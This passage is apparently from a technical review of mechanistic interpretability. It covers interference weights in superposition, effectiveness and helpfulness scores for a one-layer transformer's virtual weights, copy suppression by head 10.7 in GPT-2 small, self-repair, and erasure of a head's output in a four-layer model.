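Subtracting an ideal weight also suggests that the observed weight is a sum of separate parts, which may be false. Suppose a network has to double two features that never occur together, and stores them in a single dimension with opposite signs. One weight of 2 doubles both. If the weights of the two circuits added, the shared weight would be 4. Olah and colleagues note that some methods for splitting a network's parameters into components assume that weights add this way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such methods can separate interference from intended connections.

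The loss definition has its own problem, because it tests one weight at a time. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) pointed out that weights may interact when several are removed together. If two weights cancel each other, for example, deleting either one does damage, so both appear useful, yet deleting both changes nothing. They instead rebuilt the second toy model, used gradient descent to rank all its weights by importance, and measured the loss with only the highest-ranked weights kept. The loss was lower with some of the interference weights removed than in the intact model.

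### Expanding a transformer into 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson applied the loss definition to a transformer trained on English text and computer code. The transformer has about 2.9 million parameters, one layer, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has no normalisation or bias terms, so every path between two nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices.

The neurons are hard to interpret, so they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to take the place of the MLP. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the context has 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. The products form six families:

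| Family | What one weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | An input to a logit, by the direct path | 21.0 million |
| Features → Logits | A transcoder feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | An attended input to a logit, for one head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → Features | An input to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → OV → Features | An attended input to a feature, for one head | 83.9 million |
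| QK | A pair of inputs to an attention score, for one head | 104.9 million |

There are 331 million of these weights in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model. Together they reproduce the transformer's output exactly, except for the transcoder's errors. A separate correction for each token accounts for those errors, but it can't be read from the tables because computing it requires running the original MLP.

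### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Let $a$ be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits on some input, and let $p$ be the output probabilities. Turner, Wu and Batson define

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb E_x$ is an average over the training text, and $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of the entries of $a$ when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The variance is zero if the weight raises every logit equally, as it should be, because such a change does not affect the softmax output. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the weight, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

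For a weight that feeds a single logit $j$, it simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb E_x\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source. This explains how a large weight can do nothing. Suppose the source is fully active. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08. The smaller weight is ten thousand times as effective.

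A weight that feeds a transcoder feature may matter because it keeps the feature off, but a formula that counted only active features would score such a weight as zero. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore recompute the feature's activation without the weight and use the change in activation.

Effectiveness doesn't show whether the change improves the prediction. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. The loss on one token is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. For a weight that feeds logit $j$, removal multiplies the exponential of that logit by $e^{-sw}$ and leaves all the others alone. Working through the softmax gives

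$$\text{helpfulness}(w)=\mathbb E_x\bigl[\log\bigl(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr)+sw\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf 1_{j=t}$ is 1 if token $j$ really does come next and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for other tokens. The second term is the benefit of having raised the right answer.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding whether a weight helps or hurts on average takes a great deal of text. With the formula, this takes little compute for the three families that feed the logits. It takes a lot for the other three, and Turner, Wu and Batson measured helpfulness across the whole model on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

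### The largest weight from "IN"

The model correctly completes ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting the token "E" after "IN". None of the three paths ranks "E" first. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the only candidate that gets a fairly high score from all three.

On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. The indicator in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero for this weight, and because the weight is positive, it makes the prediction slightly worse every time "IN" appears. Turner, Wu and Batson argue that the weight would have no reason to be large if training could set virtual weights directly, so they attribute it to weight superposition. A badly chosen feature can't explain it, because both ends of the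 connection are ordinary tokens.

The weight does very little harm. Other paths keep "utions" so improbable that the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries are plausible endings in capitals.

The typical weight from "IN" to the logits is about a third as large as the largest, while the typical effectiveness is ten thousand times smaller than the highest. Size therefore varies too little to pick out the few weights that matter.

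For some features, though, the largest weights are the ones that matter. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress " European" and " fran". Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top. A reader with only the tables might guess that the Arabic tokens were noise, but only if they already knew what the feature responds to.

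### Position weights that cancel

Large weights can be misleading for reasons other than harmless interference. In another of the examples, the weights have real effects that a different path removes.

This feature fires on newlines, mainly inside repeated blocks of declarations in code. Its largest positive direct input weights all come from positions in the context, so someone reading those weights would expect it to depend on position. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights.

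Position also reaches the feature through attention, because the heads move position vectors along with token vectors. Turner, Wu and Batson compared this attention input with the direct input at every position of 271 texts. When the direct input rose by 1, the attention input fell by 0.993 on average, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variation ($r^2=0.912$). The sum of the two inputs is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input the feature needs to fire.

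The text the feature attends to determines whether it fires. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to code such as "public" and ");" and receive similar amounts of input from it. The negative direct weights make the other whitespace tokens need more input to reach the threshold, so usually only newlines reach it. These negative weights and the weak newline weight rank highest by effectiveness.

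We could not have found this from the direct weights alone. The OV weights for position are also fixed, but their contribution depends on the attention pattern, which changes with the input. The cancellation was measured and has exceptions, so it doesn't soundly bound the feature's total input from position. Bounding the two paths separately would be sound, but it would lose the cancellation, as interval arithmetic does with $x-x$.

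### How many weights matter

Turner, Wu and Batson tested how much of the expanded model could be removed by deleting weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on new text. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly.

| Share of weights deleted | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
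| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Deleting the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. But 50 million weights is still about 17 times the original transformer's parameter count. When only 1% of the weights remained, close to the original count, the model performed much worse.

The great majority of the most effective weights are helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights spread across the range, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones are mixed. We would expect this pattern because training pushes strongly against weights that do serious damage, but only weakly against those that barely affect the output.

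In a larger random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still amounted to tens of percent. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that keeping 2.4% of all weights would preserve 90% of the benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. These figures come from adding up effects measured one weight at a time, so they may not hold for deleting millions of weights together.

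Removing interference therefore doesn't make this model readable. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better way of scoring weights wouldn't change that, and that progress depends on finding better units than single tokens and transcoder features. If tokens acted through their language or part of speech, for example, a few connections between groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. Other researchers train transformers to have few nonzero weights from the start.

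### Exact weights and average effects

Like every direct-path entry in a model without LayerNorm, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is exactly what the direct path adds to the "utions" logit whenever the current token is "IN", regardless of the earlier tokens. This does not mean the model predicts "utions" after "IN", because other paths also contribute to that logit. In models with more layers, later layers may also erase what an earlier component added.

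Effectiveness and helpfulness measure what people usually want to know, but they are not sound because both are averages over a body of text. An increase of 0.011 nats shows that the reduced model predicts ordinary text almost as well as the full one, but it doesn't bound how much the two differ on a particular prompt.

A proof by pessimal ablation would instead have to assume the worst case for the deleted weights. A large interference weight would then count fully toward the bound, even if other paths always suppress its target in practice. To ignore the weight soundly, someone would have to prove that the suppression never fails. Interference therefore makes the largest weights misleading to read and worst-case bounds looser.

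### Corrections for larger models

Measuring every weight is infeasible for large models. Olah and colleagues mention replacement networks with tens of millions of features, which have at least $10^{14}$ pairs. Researchers therefore use a correction that takes less computation, based on coactivation, or how often two features are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

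Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their activations. Expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) are

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij}=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathbf 1_{a_j>0}\,a_i\bigr]\,V_{ij},\qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

ERA is the average input that feature $j$ receives from feature $i$, counting that input as zero whenever $j$ is inactive. TWERA gives more importance to moments when $j$ is strongly active, and divides by $\mathbb E[a_j]$ to avoid lowering the score of rarely active targets. Both scores are zero if the two features are never active together, however large the weight between them.

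These corrections can also change the ranking in ways other than removing interference. A weight of 0.1 between features that often fire together may score higher than a weight of 5 between features that rarely do. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the dataset, so it is no longer a reading of weights alone. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably keeps another off, the two never coactivate, so the connection between them gets a score of zero.

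Arora and colleagues found that ERA and TWERA were much worse than gradient-based methods at identifying important weights in their version of the toy model. Turner, Wu and Batson, however, found that effectiveness and a version of expected attribution modified to handle inhibition gave quite similar results in the small transformer.

Another way to avoid the problem is to study one prompt at a time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* contrasts the channels that the weights permit with those that a single prompt uses. An attribution graph traces only the channels that the prompt uses, so it leaves out connections from inactive features. Olah and colleagues studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, but each graph covers only its own prompt.

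### Whether interference is safe to ignore

Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore most interference weights, because these weights are close to noise and don't help the model with its training task. They are not fully convinced, and suggest that whether we can understand whole models from their weights may depend on whether this is right. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. In the pentagon example, the interference weights produced a completely wrong answer when two features appeared in an unfamiliar combination.

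There is good evidence that superposition is linked to vulnerability to adversarial attacks in small networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy models with different amounts of superposition. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except in one case where features paired up in opposite directions. Training the models to resist attacks also reduced their superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which is only indirect evidence of less superposition.

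Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the attacks from the weights. Their toy classifier compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. Among changes of a given size, the one that most favours class $k$ over class $j$ is proportional to

$$W_e^T(w_k-w_j).$$

This formula contains the overlaps between class directions, including those of classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$. A standard search algorithm that ran the network found attacks pointing in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

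In vision transformers, the overlaps between class directions also predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, but how well they did so depended on how much the network compressed its representation. On a set of photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The strongest result therefore comes from a severely constrained network, which was only 59% accurate on unaltered images. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

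Neither group attacked a language model. An attacker of a language model has to choose whole tokens and can't change every feature slightly, which may make interference harder to exploit. The measurements of Turner, Wu and Batson don't show whether it does, because they all use ordinary text. A weight with no effect on half a billion tokens may still matter on a prompt designed to make its target plausible.

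## A suppression head in GPT-2 small and the input it really receives

Turner, Wu and Batson could expand their transformer completely because it has a single layer, whose heads take only tokens and positions as input. GPT-2 small has twelve layers. The residual stream entering its head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from 0) is a sum of 132 vectors: the token embedding, the position embedding, and the outputs of 120 earlier heads and ten MLPs. An attention score multiplies one such sum by another, so even with LayerNorm's scale held fixed it has $132^2$, or 17,424, terms, and a table of scores between token embeddings contains only one of them.

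This head is a good test of weight readings because McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, read its function from the weights and then checked that reading on ordinary text. The head's output agrees fairly well with the weights, but its attention pattern agrees much less.

### The effective embedding

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so $W_U=W_E^T$. The table for the direct path is then $W_E^TW_E$, and its entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is the dot product $e_a\cdot e_b$ of their embeddings. This table is symmetric, so it gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", although only the first order is common in English. The final LayerNorm disturbs the symmetry, but its adjustments depend on each token separately and can't encode that one particular word follows another.

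The table also favours repetition. For the token $a$ with the longest embedding, $e_a\cdot e_b\le|e_a||e_b|\le|e_a|^2$, so the direct path alone would predict that $a$ follows $a$. Some later component has to convert a token's vector into one more useful for prediction, and the first MLP is well placed to do so.

McDougall and colleagues therefore replace the raw embedding with what they call the effective embedding, $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, which is the output of the first MLP when the first attention layer is switched off and the MLP receives only the token's embedding. The MLP is nonlinear, but it has only about 50,000 possible inputs here, so a program can compute all the outputs from the weights alone.

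Subtracting the raw embedding from the stream just after the first MLP slightly improved the average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044, on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents. On average, then, later layers don't need the raw embedding. The effective embedding may still not be enough, because in a real run the first MLP also receives the output of the first attention layer, which depends on the other tokens.

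### Two heads that oppose the right answer

Head 10.7 first became known through a study of indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56. The paper traced most of this preference to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

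Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the residual stream at each name, taken just after the first MLP, by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. With the OV matrix's sign reversed, the name was among the top five outputs 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. They speculated that the two heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it predicts the wrong name.

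McDougall and colleagues found a more general rule, which they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the token's logit. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, but head 10.7 lowers its logit, so "war" becomes the top prediction. In a sample from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, 80% met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

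### What the head writes

The weights give a prediction for the head's output through the table

$$W_U\,W_OW_V\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each column lists what the head would add to every logit, up to LayerNorm's scaling, if it attended to only one token and that token's position held only its effective embedding. A head that suppresses copying should have very negative diagonal entries. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten the head suppresses most, and for 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "their" and "this".

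For comparison, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. For every pair of positions where the head's attention exceeded 10%, they projected what the head moved between them onto the vocabulary. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of the pairs.

The two percentages are close, but the first counts each vocabulary entry once and the second counts pairs as often as they occur, so their difference isn't an error rate for the table. Still, the suppression persists at real positions, where the head's input includes the outputs of ten layers as well as a token.

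The head also suppresses close relatives of the token it attends to, which the diagonal does not show. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

Both calculations ignore the head's effects through later layers, as direct logit attribution always does. This causes limited error here because most of the head's effect on the loss comes through its direct path to the logits.

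### What the head should attend to

Predicting the attention is harder, because the query depends on what the model expects next. If earlier layers predict "love", the stream at the current position should contain some of the unembedding vector of "love". McDougall and colleagues therefore computed

$$W_U\,W_Q^TW_K\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where each row stands for a predicted token and each column for a token to attend to. In 95.72% of the rows, the diagonal entry is the largest of about 50,000. When the model predicts a token, the head should therefore prefer that token to any other in the vocabulary.

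Because GPT-2's embedding and unembedding are the same matrix, head 10.7 might just match similar vectors. To test this, the researchers used effective embeddings for both the query and the key, and the diagonal stood out much less. Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, shows the opposite pattern. So head 10.7 seems to respond to the predicted token rather than the current one.

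The table describes an idealised input that does not occur at any real position in layer 10. The query contains only one unembedding vector, and the key contains only one effective embedding. McDougall and colleagues scaled both vectors to the length that LayerNorm would give them.

### How much of the head the rule covers

The best-known result about this head is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what it does. The figure comes from an experiment that removes everything except the described mechanism. On the output side, whatever the head moves from a token may only lower that same token's logit. On the attention side, only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly may contribute, and the average replaces the contributions of the rest. The score is

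$$1-\frac{D_{\text{rule}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

where $D_{\text{rule}}$ is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the restricted model. $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the same quantity when the average replaces the head's entire direct output.

The score is 82% for the net change in loss but only 45% for the absolute change, where benefits and harms can't cancel. The head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. The test is also fairly lenient, since many other heads in the last three layers score above 50%, although head 10.7 scores highest.

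More importantly for weight readings, the experiment takes the attention weights from the running model and only filters them. It shows that the head's useful attention goes to predicted tokens, but not that we could calculate that attention from the table.

### Where real attention departs from the table

McDougall and colleagues also tested the calculation, in their appendices. They first simplified the keys by keeping only the part of each key's input that lies along the token's effective embedding. They did this for the two tokens with the most attention in the predictions where the head helps most. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change. It fell by a median of 0.09, and by at least 0.19 for a quarter of the tokens.

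A better stand-in for the key comes from running the model with each position allowed to attend only to itself and the start of the text. This captures what ten layers do to a token on its own, and it reduced the median change to −0.06. Some of the real attention still depends on what the layers add from context.

Simplifying the query did more damage. The researchers recomputed the attention to each token from only the part of the query's input along that token's unembedding vector, and left the head's output untouched:

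| What the experiment keeps | Share of the head's effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Real attention, filtered to strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Real attention, output limited to suppressing the attended token | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from unembedding directions | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and fitted corrections | 61% |

The last row adds the directions of related words and a scale and offset for each vocabulary token. These corrections are fitted to data, so the 61% no longer measures a reading of the weights alone. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the real head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers take this as a sign that the calculation missed cases of copy suppression, not that the head has an unrelated second function.

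The rows with 95.2% and 25% show that the head does attend to tokens that the model predicts, but detects the prediction largely through directions other than the unembedding vector, which the reading missed. On the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues split the head's preference for the correct name over the other one into parts. The largest parts came from two name movers on the query side and the first MLP on the key side, as the reading implies. But for both name movers, the part of their output perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding vector mattered slightly more than the part along it. They could not say what the perpendicular part represents.

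In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing recall that they long believed the unembedding vector was the main query input, because every experiment they had run agreed with this. They found the mistake only when they projected the query's input onto that vector in the running model. The 95.72% figure was correct, but it applied to inputs that the head doesn't receive.

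### The margin a sound prediction needs

How large would an entry's lead in the table have to be for the real attention to follow it? Write the query's input as $u+p$, where $u$ is the unembedding part and $p$ is everything else, and the input of key $j$ as $e_j+r_j$, where $e_j$ is the effective embedding. These are the vectors after LayerNorm, so $p$ and $r_j$ also absorb any change of scale. With $M=W_Q^TW_K$ and the fixed scaling factor included in $M$, the score is

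$$s_j=\underbrace{u^TMe_j}_{t_j}+\underbrace{u^TMr_j+p^TMe_j+p^TMr_j}_{\varepsilon_j}.$$

The table supplies the token-only term $t_j$. The other three terms involve what earlier layers have written, beyond the predicted token itself. Suppose someone proves that $|\varepsilon_j|\le B$ for every key. Then for any two keys,

$$s_1-s_2\;\ge\;(t_1-t_2)-2B.$$

With no information besides $B$, the first key is certain to score higher if and only if its token-only lead exceeds $2B$. If the lead is $2B$ or less, the bound allows $\varepsilon_1=-B$ and $\varepsilon_2=B$, which would make the second key tie or win.

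Take an invented case with ten tokens in the context. The model predicts "love", which has a token-only score of 9, and every other token scores at most 4. The softmax bound from the one-layer models then gives:

| Bound $B$ | Smallest possible lead | Is "love" certain to score highest? | Guaranteed attention to "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Yes | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.23 |
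| 3 | −1 | No | 0.04 |

With an uncertainty of 2 per key, even a lead of 5 in the table of weights guarantees less than a quarter of the attention. The 95.72% figure doesn't improve this guarantee, because it measures how often the diagonal entry comes first, not how far ahead it is.

A useful $B$ is hard to find. LayerNorm fixes the length of its output, apart from learned factors that an analyst can merge into the matrices. A bound based only on this length is sound but can never certify anything. Let $L$ be the largest score that two vectors of that length can produce. The real score and the token-only score both lie between $-L$ and $L$, so they can differ by up to $2L$. With $B=2L$, the required lead is $4L$, but no two token-only scores are more than $2L$ apart. A better bound needs limits on what ten layers can write. McDougall and colleagues didn't try to derive such limits, but verification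 methods for attention are designed to supply them.

Bounding the difference between two keys directly can lower the required lead, because both keys share the same query. Suppose the extra terms add the same amount, between −2 and 2, to every key, plus an individual amount between −0.5 and 0.5. Bounding each key separately gives $B=2.5$ and a required lead of 5. The shared amount cancels in the difference, so a lead of just over 1 is enough.

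The IOI measurements suggest that even this may not be enough for head 10.7. In the contributions from the name movers, the perpendicular part is slightly larger than the part predictable from the table, and it happens to have the same sign. A bound on its size alone would not rule out the perpendicular part completely cancelling the predictable part. To certify the head's preference, someone would have to prove that the two parts always have the same sign.

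### Self-repair

Head 10.7 also makes it harder to predict what happens when part of the model is removed. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail at the IOI task, but the correct name's lead fell by only 5% because other heads had changed their behaviour, an effect researchers call self-repair. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the correct name relative to the other, now slightly favoured the correct name.

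Copy suppression accounts for part of this. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the lead of "Mary", and a suppression head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the name mover lowers the lead by only 2, not the 3 it contributes in the intact model, because the suppression head then has no prediction to suppress and its −1 disappears too.

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the lead before the removal, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. A head's share of the repair is

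$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i(y_i-x_i)}.$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which attend more to the correct name when the name movers are removed and then copy it. The weights contain some evidence for this difference. Multiplying a name mover's OV matrix into a later head's QK matrix, for 141 names, shows that a copied name increases attention from the suppression heads and decreases it from the backup heads. The unembedding vector is again only part of the explanation, since removing its direction from the signal barely changed most of the backup heads.

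Self-repair is consistent with the exact identities of the path expansion, because those identities hold for the attention weights of one particular run. Deleting a head makes later heads recompute their attention, so the head's contribution in an intact run can't soundly predict the effect of deleting it. For example, when an experiment removes suppression head 10.7, the token it would have suppressed stays prominent, and the other suppression head, 11.10, suppresses it more.

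The effect also occurs beyond GPT-2 and sentences about names. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but the logits still changed by a small but noticeable amount.

Why models learn this is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Those models also have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so suppressing the direct path's tendency to repeat can't be the whole reason such heads exist.

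### False statements and true ones

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) later tested the two heads on text that contradicts facts the model had learned, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small repeated the false answer in 96% of cases. Of the attention heads' total opposition to that answer, head 10.7 supplied 33% and head 11.10 supplied 37%. Both heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple", and *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirmed this. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

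The table of output weights suggests that these heads don't detect falsehoods, because it shows suppression for most of the vocabulary and contains nothing about whether a statement is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting the true answer in the first sentence and strengthening the same heads. The model then gave the true answer less often, in under 70% of cases when they multiplied the attention by ten. The reading from the weights correctly predicted the direction of the change on this input, which is unusual for the model.

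Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62% of the original experiment's GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the answer. With the heads strengthened tenfold, the model answered truthfully on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the others. The heads only remove one candidate answer, so the true answer has to come from the rest of the model.

### Similar heads in other models

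Other methods have found the same two heads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the weights alone to classify both as suppressing names. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) found both with an automatic search based on the heads' activations, and reports this as an advantage over an earlier search method. A search that looks only for components that help with a task can easily miss heads like these.

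GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, has comparable heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes one, 19.1, that lowers the model's prediction of whatever token it attends to. McDougall and colleagues computed their attention table for every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that counted most against the right answer on the IOI task. In larger models they found no head that was as clear an example as 10.7.

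*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed look at a larger model. The researchers asked Llama-2, Meta's chat model, factual questions and forbade it to use the word that was the correct answer. They mainly used the version with 7 billion parameters. About 35 of the model's 1,057 components were enough to produce the full suppression. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and their OV circuits tended to suppress the attended token.

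The attention was again hard to explain. The top head attended fully to the forbidden word only when both its key and its query included what earlier layers had added. The heads also differed greatly from one another. After what they call a moderate amount of effort, the researchers couldn't work out the complete attention mechanism of even one head.

The researchers found a mistake that the model makes because of these heads. One head tends to attend to "California" even when the word is allowed. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model correctly named California as the state where the Golden Gate Bridge is, with a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers changed the instructions to begin "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

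## Later layers that erase a head's direct effect in a four-layer model

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small has only one layer after it, and ignoring that layer caused little error. A first-layer head has more layers after it that can undo what it writes, and in one four-layer model they remove about nine tenths of its output.

### What direct logit attribution measures

Direct logit attribution scores each component by how much it adds to a token's logit. The analyst runs the model on a prompt, records the vector $c$ that the component adds to the stream at the last position, and projects it straight onto the output vocabulary, as if no later layer existed. The usual recipe, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) sets out, keeps the final LayerNorm's standard deviation $s$ at its value from the run. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, with LayerNorm's learned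 constants merged into it, the score is

$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c)=\frac{u_t\cdot c}{s}.$$

Since the residual stream is a sum, the components' scores add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Reading an OV table predicts $c$ from the weights instead of recording it, but applies the same projection and also ignores later layers.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the direct effect of removing a component as the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output, and the total effect as the change when all later components recompute theirs. With $s$ held fixed, the direct effect of setting a component's output to zero is exactly its attribution with the sign reversed.

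Suppose head A adds 3 to a logit, and a later head B reads A's output and writes back −0.9 times as much. Attribution gives A a score of +3 and B a score of −2.7. Experiments on the running model would give:

| Experiment | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Remove A and hold B's output fixed | −3 |
| Remove A and let B recompute | −0.3 |
| Remove B | +2.7 |

Both attributions are correct as direct effects, and their sum of 0.3 is also correct. But they don't show that the model relies heavily on A, or that B opposes this particular token, because B would cancel whatever A wrote. To avoid these misreadings, we can follow all of A's paths in the path expansion. A's output adds 3 to the logits directly and subtracts 2.7 through B.

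Self-repair also makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues distinguish it from erasure with a toy model, $y=x+f$, in which removing $x$ never changes $y$. Under erasure, $f=-x$, so $y$ is always 0. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 until someone removes $x$, and then takes the value $x$ had. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter must also look at $f$ in the intact model.

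### Head 0.2 of GELU-4L

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might clear parts of the residual stream for reuse, because a transformer has far more neurons and head dimensions than residual stream dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example of this in GELU-4L, a language model trained on web text and Python code. It has four layers of eight heads, a 512-dimensional residual stream, MLPs and LayerNorm.

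To find outputs that disappear, they ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data and computed the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

where $b$ is a component's output and $a$ is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. For head 0.2 (head 2 of the first layer), the ratio was about 1 once the head had written its output and stayed there through the next layer. After the attention heads of layer 2, the median was 0.12.

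The researchers then projected the output of each later component onto head 0.2's output. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of what head 0.2 had written. In a quarter of cases they removed at least 112.8%, leaving a component in the opposite direction.

Negative ratios could arise by coincidence if these heads wrote a fixed vector that happened to point the other way. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads. They kept the heads' attention patterns the same and gave every other component the original stream. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the median ratio for the individual erasing heads was close to zero. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. The ratio still fell after layer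 2, so later components seem to contribute to the erasure too.

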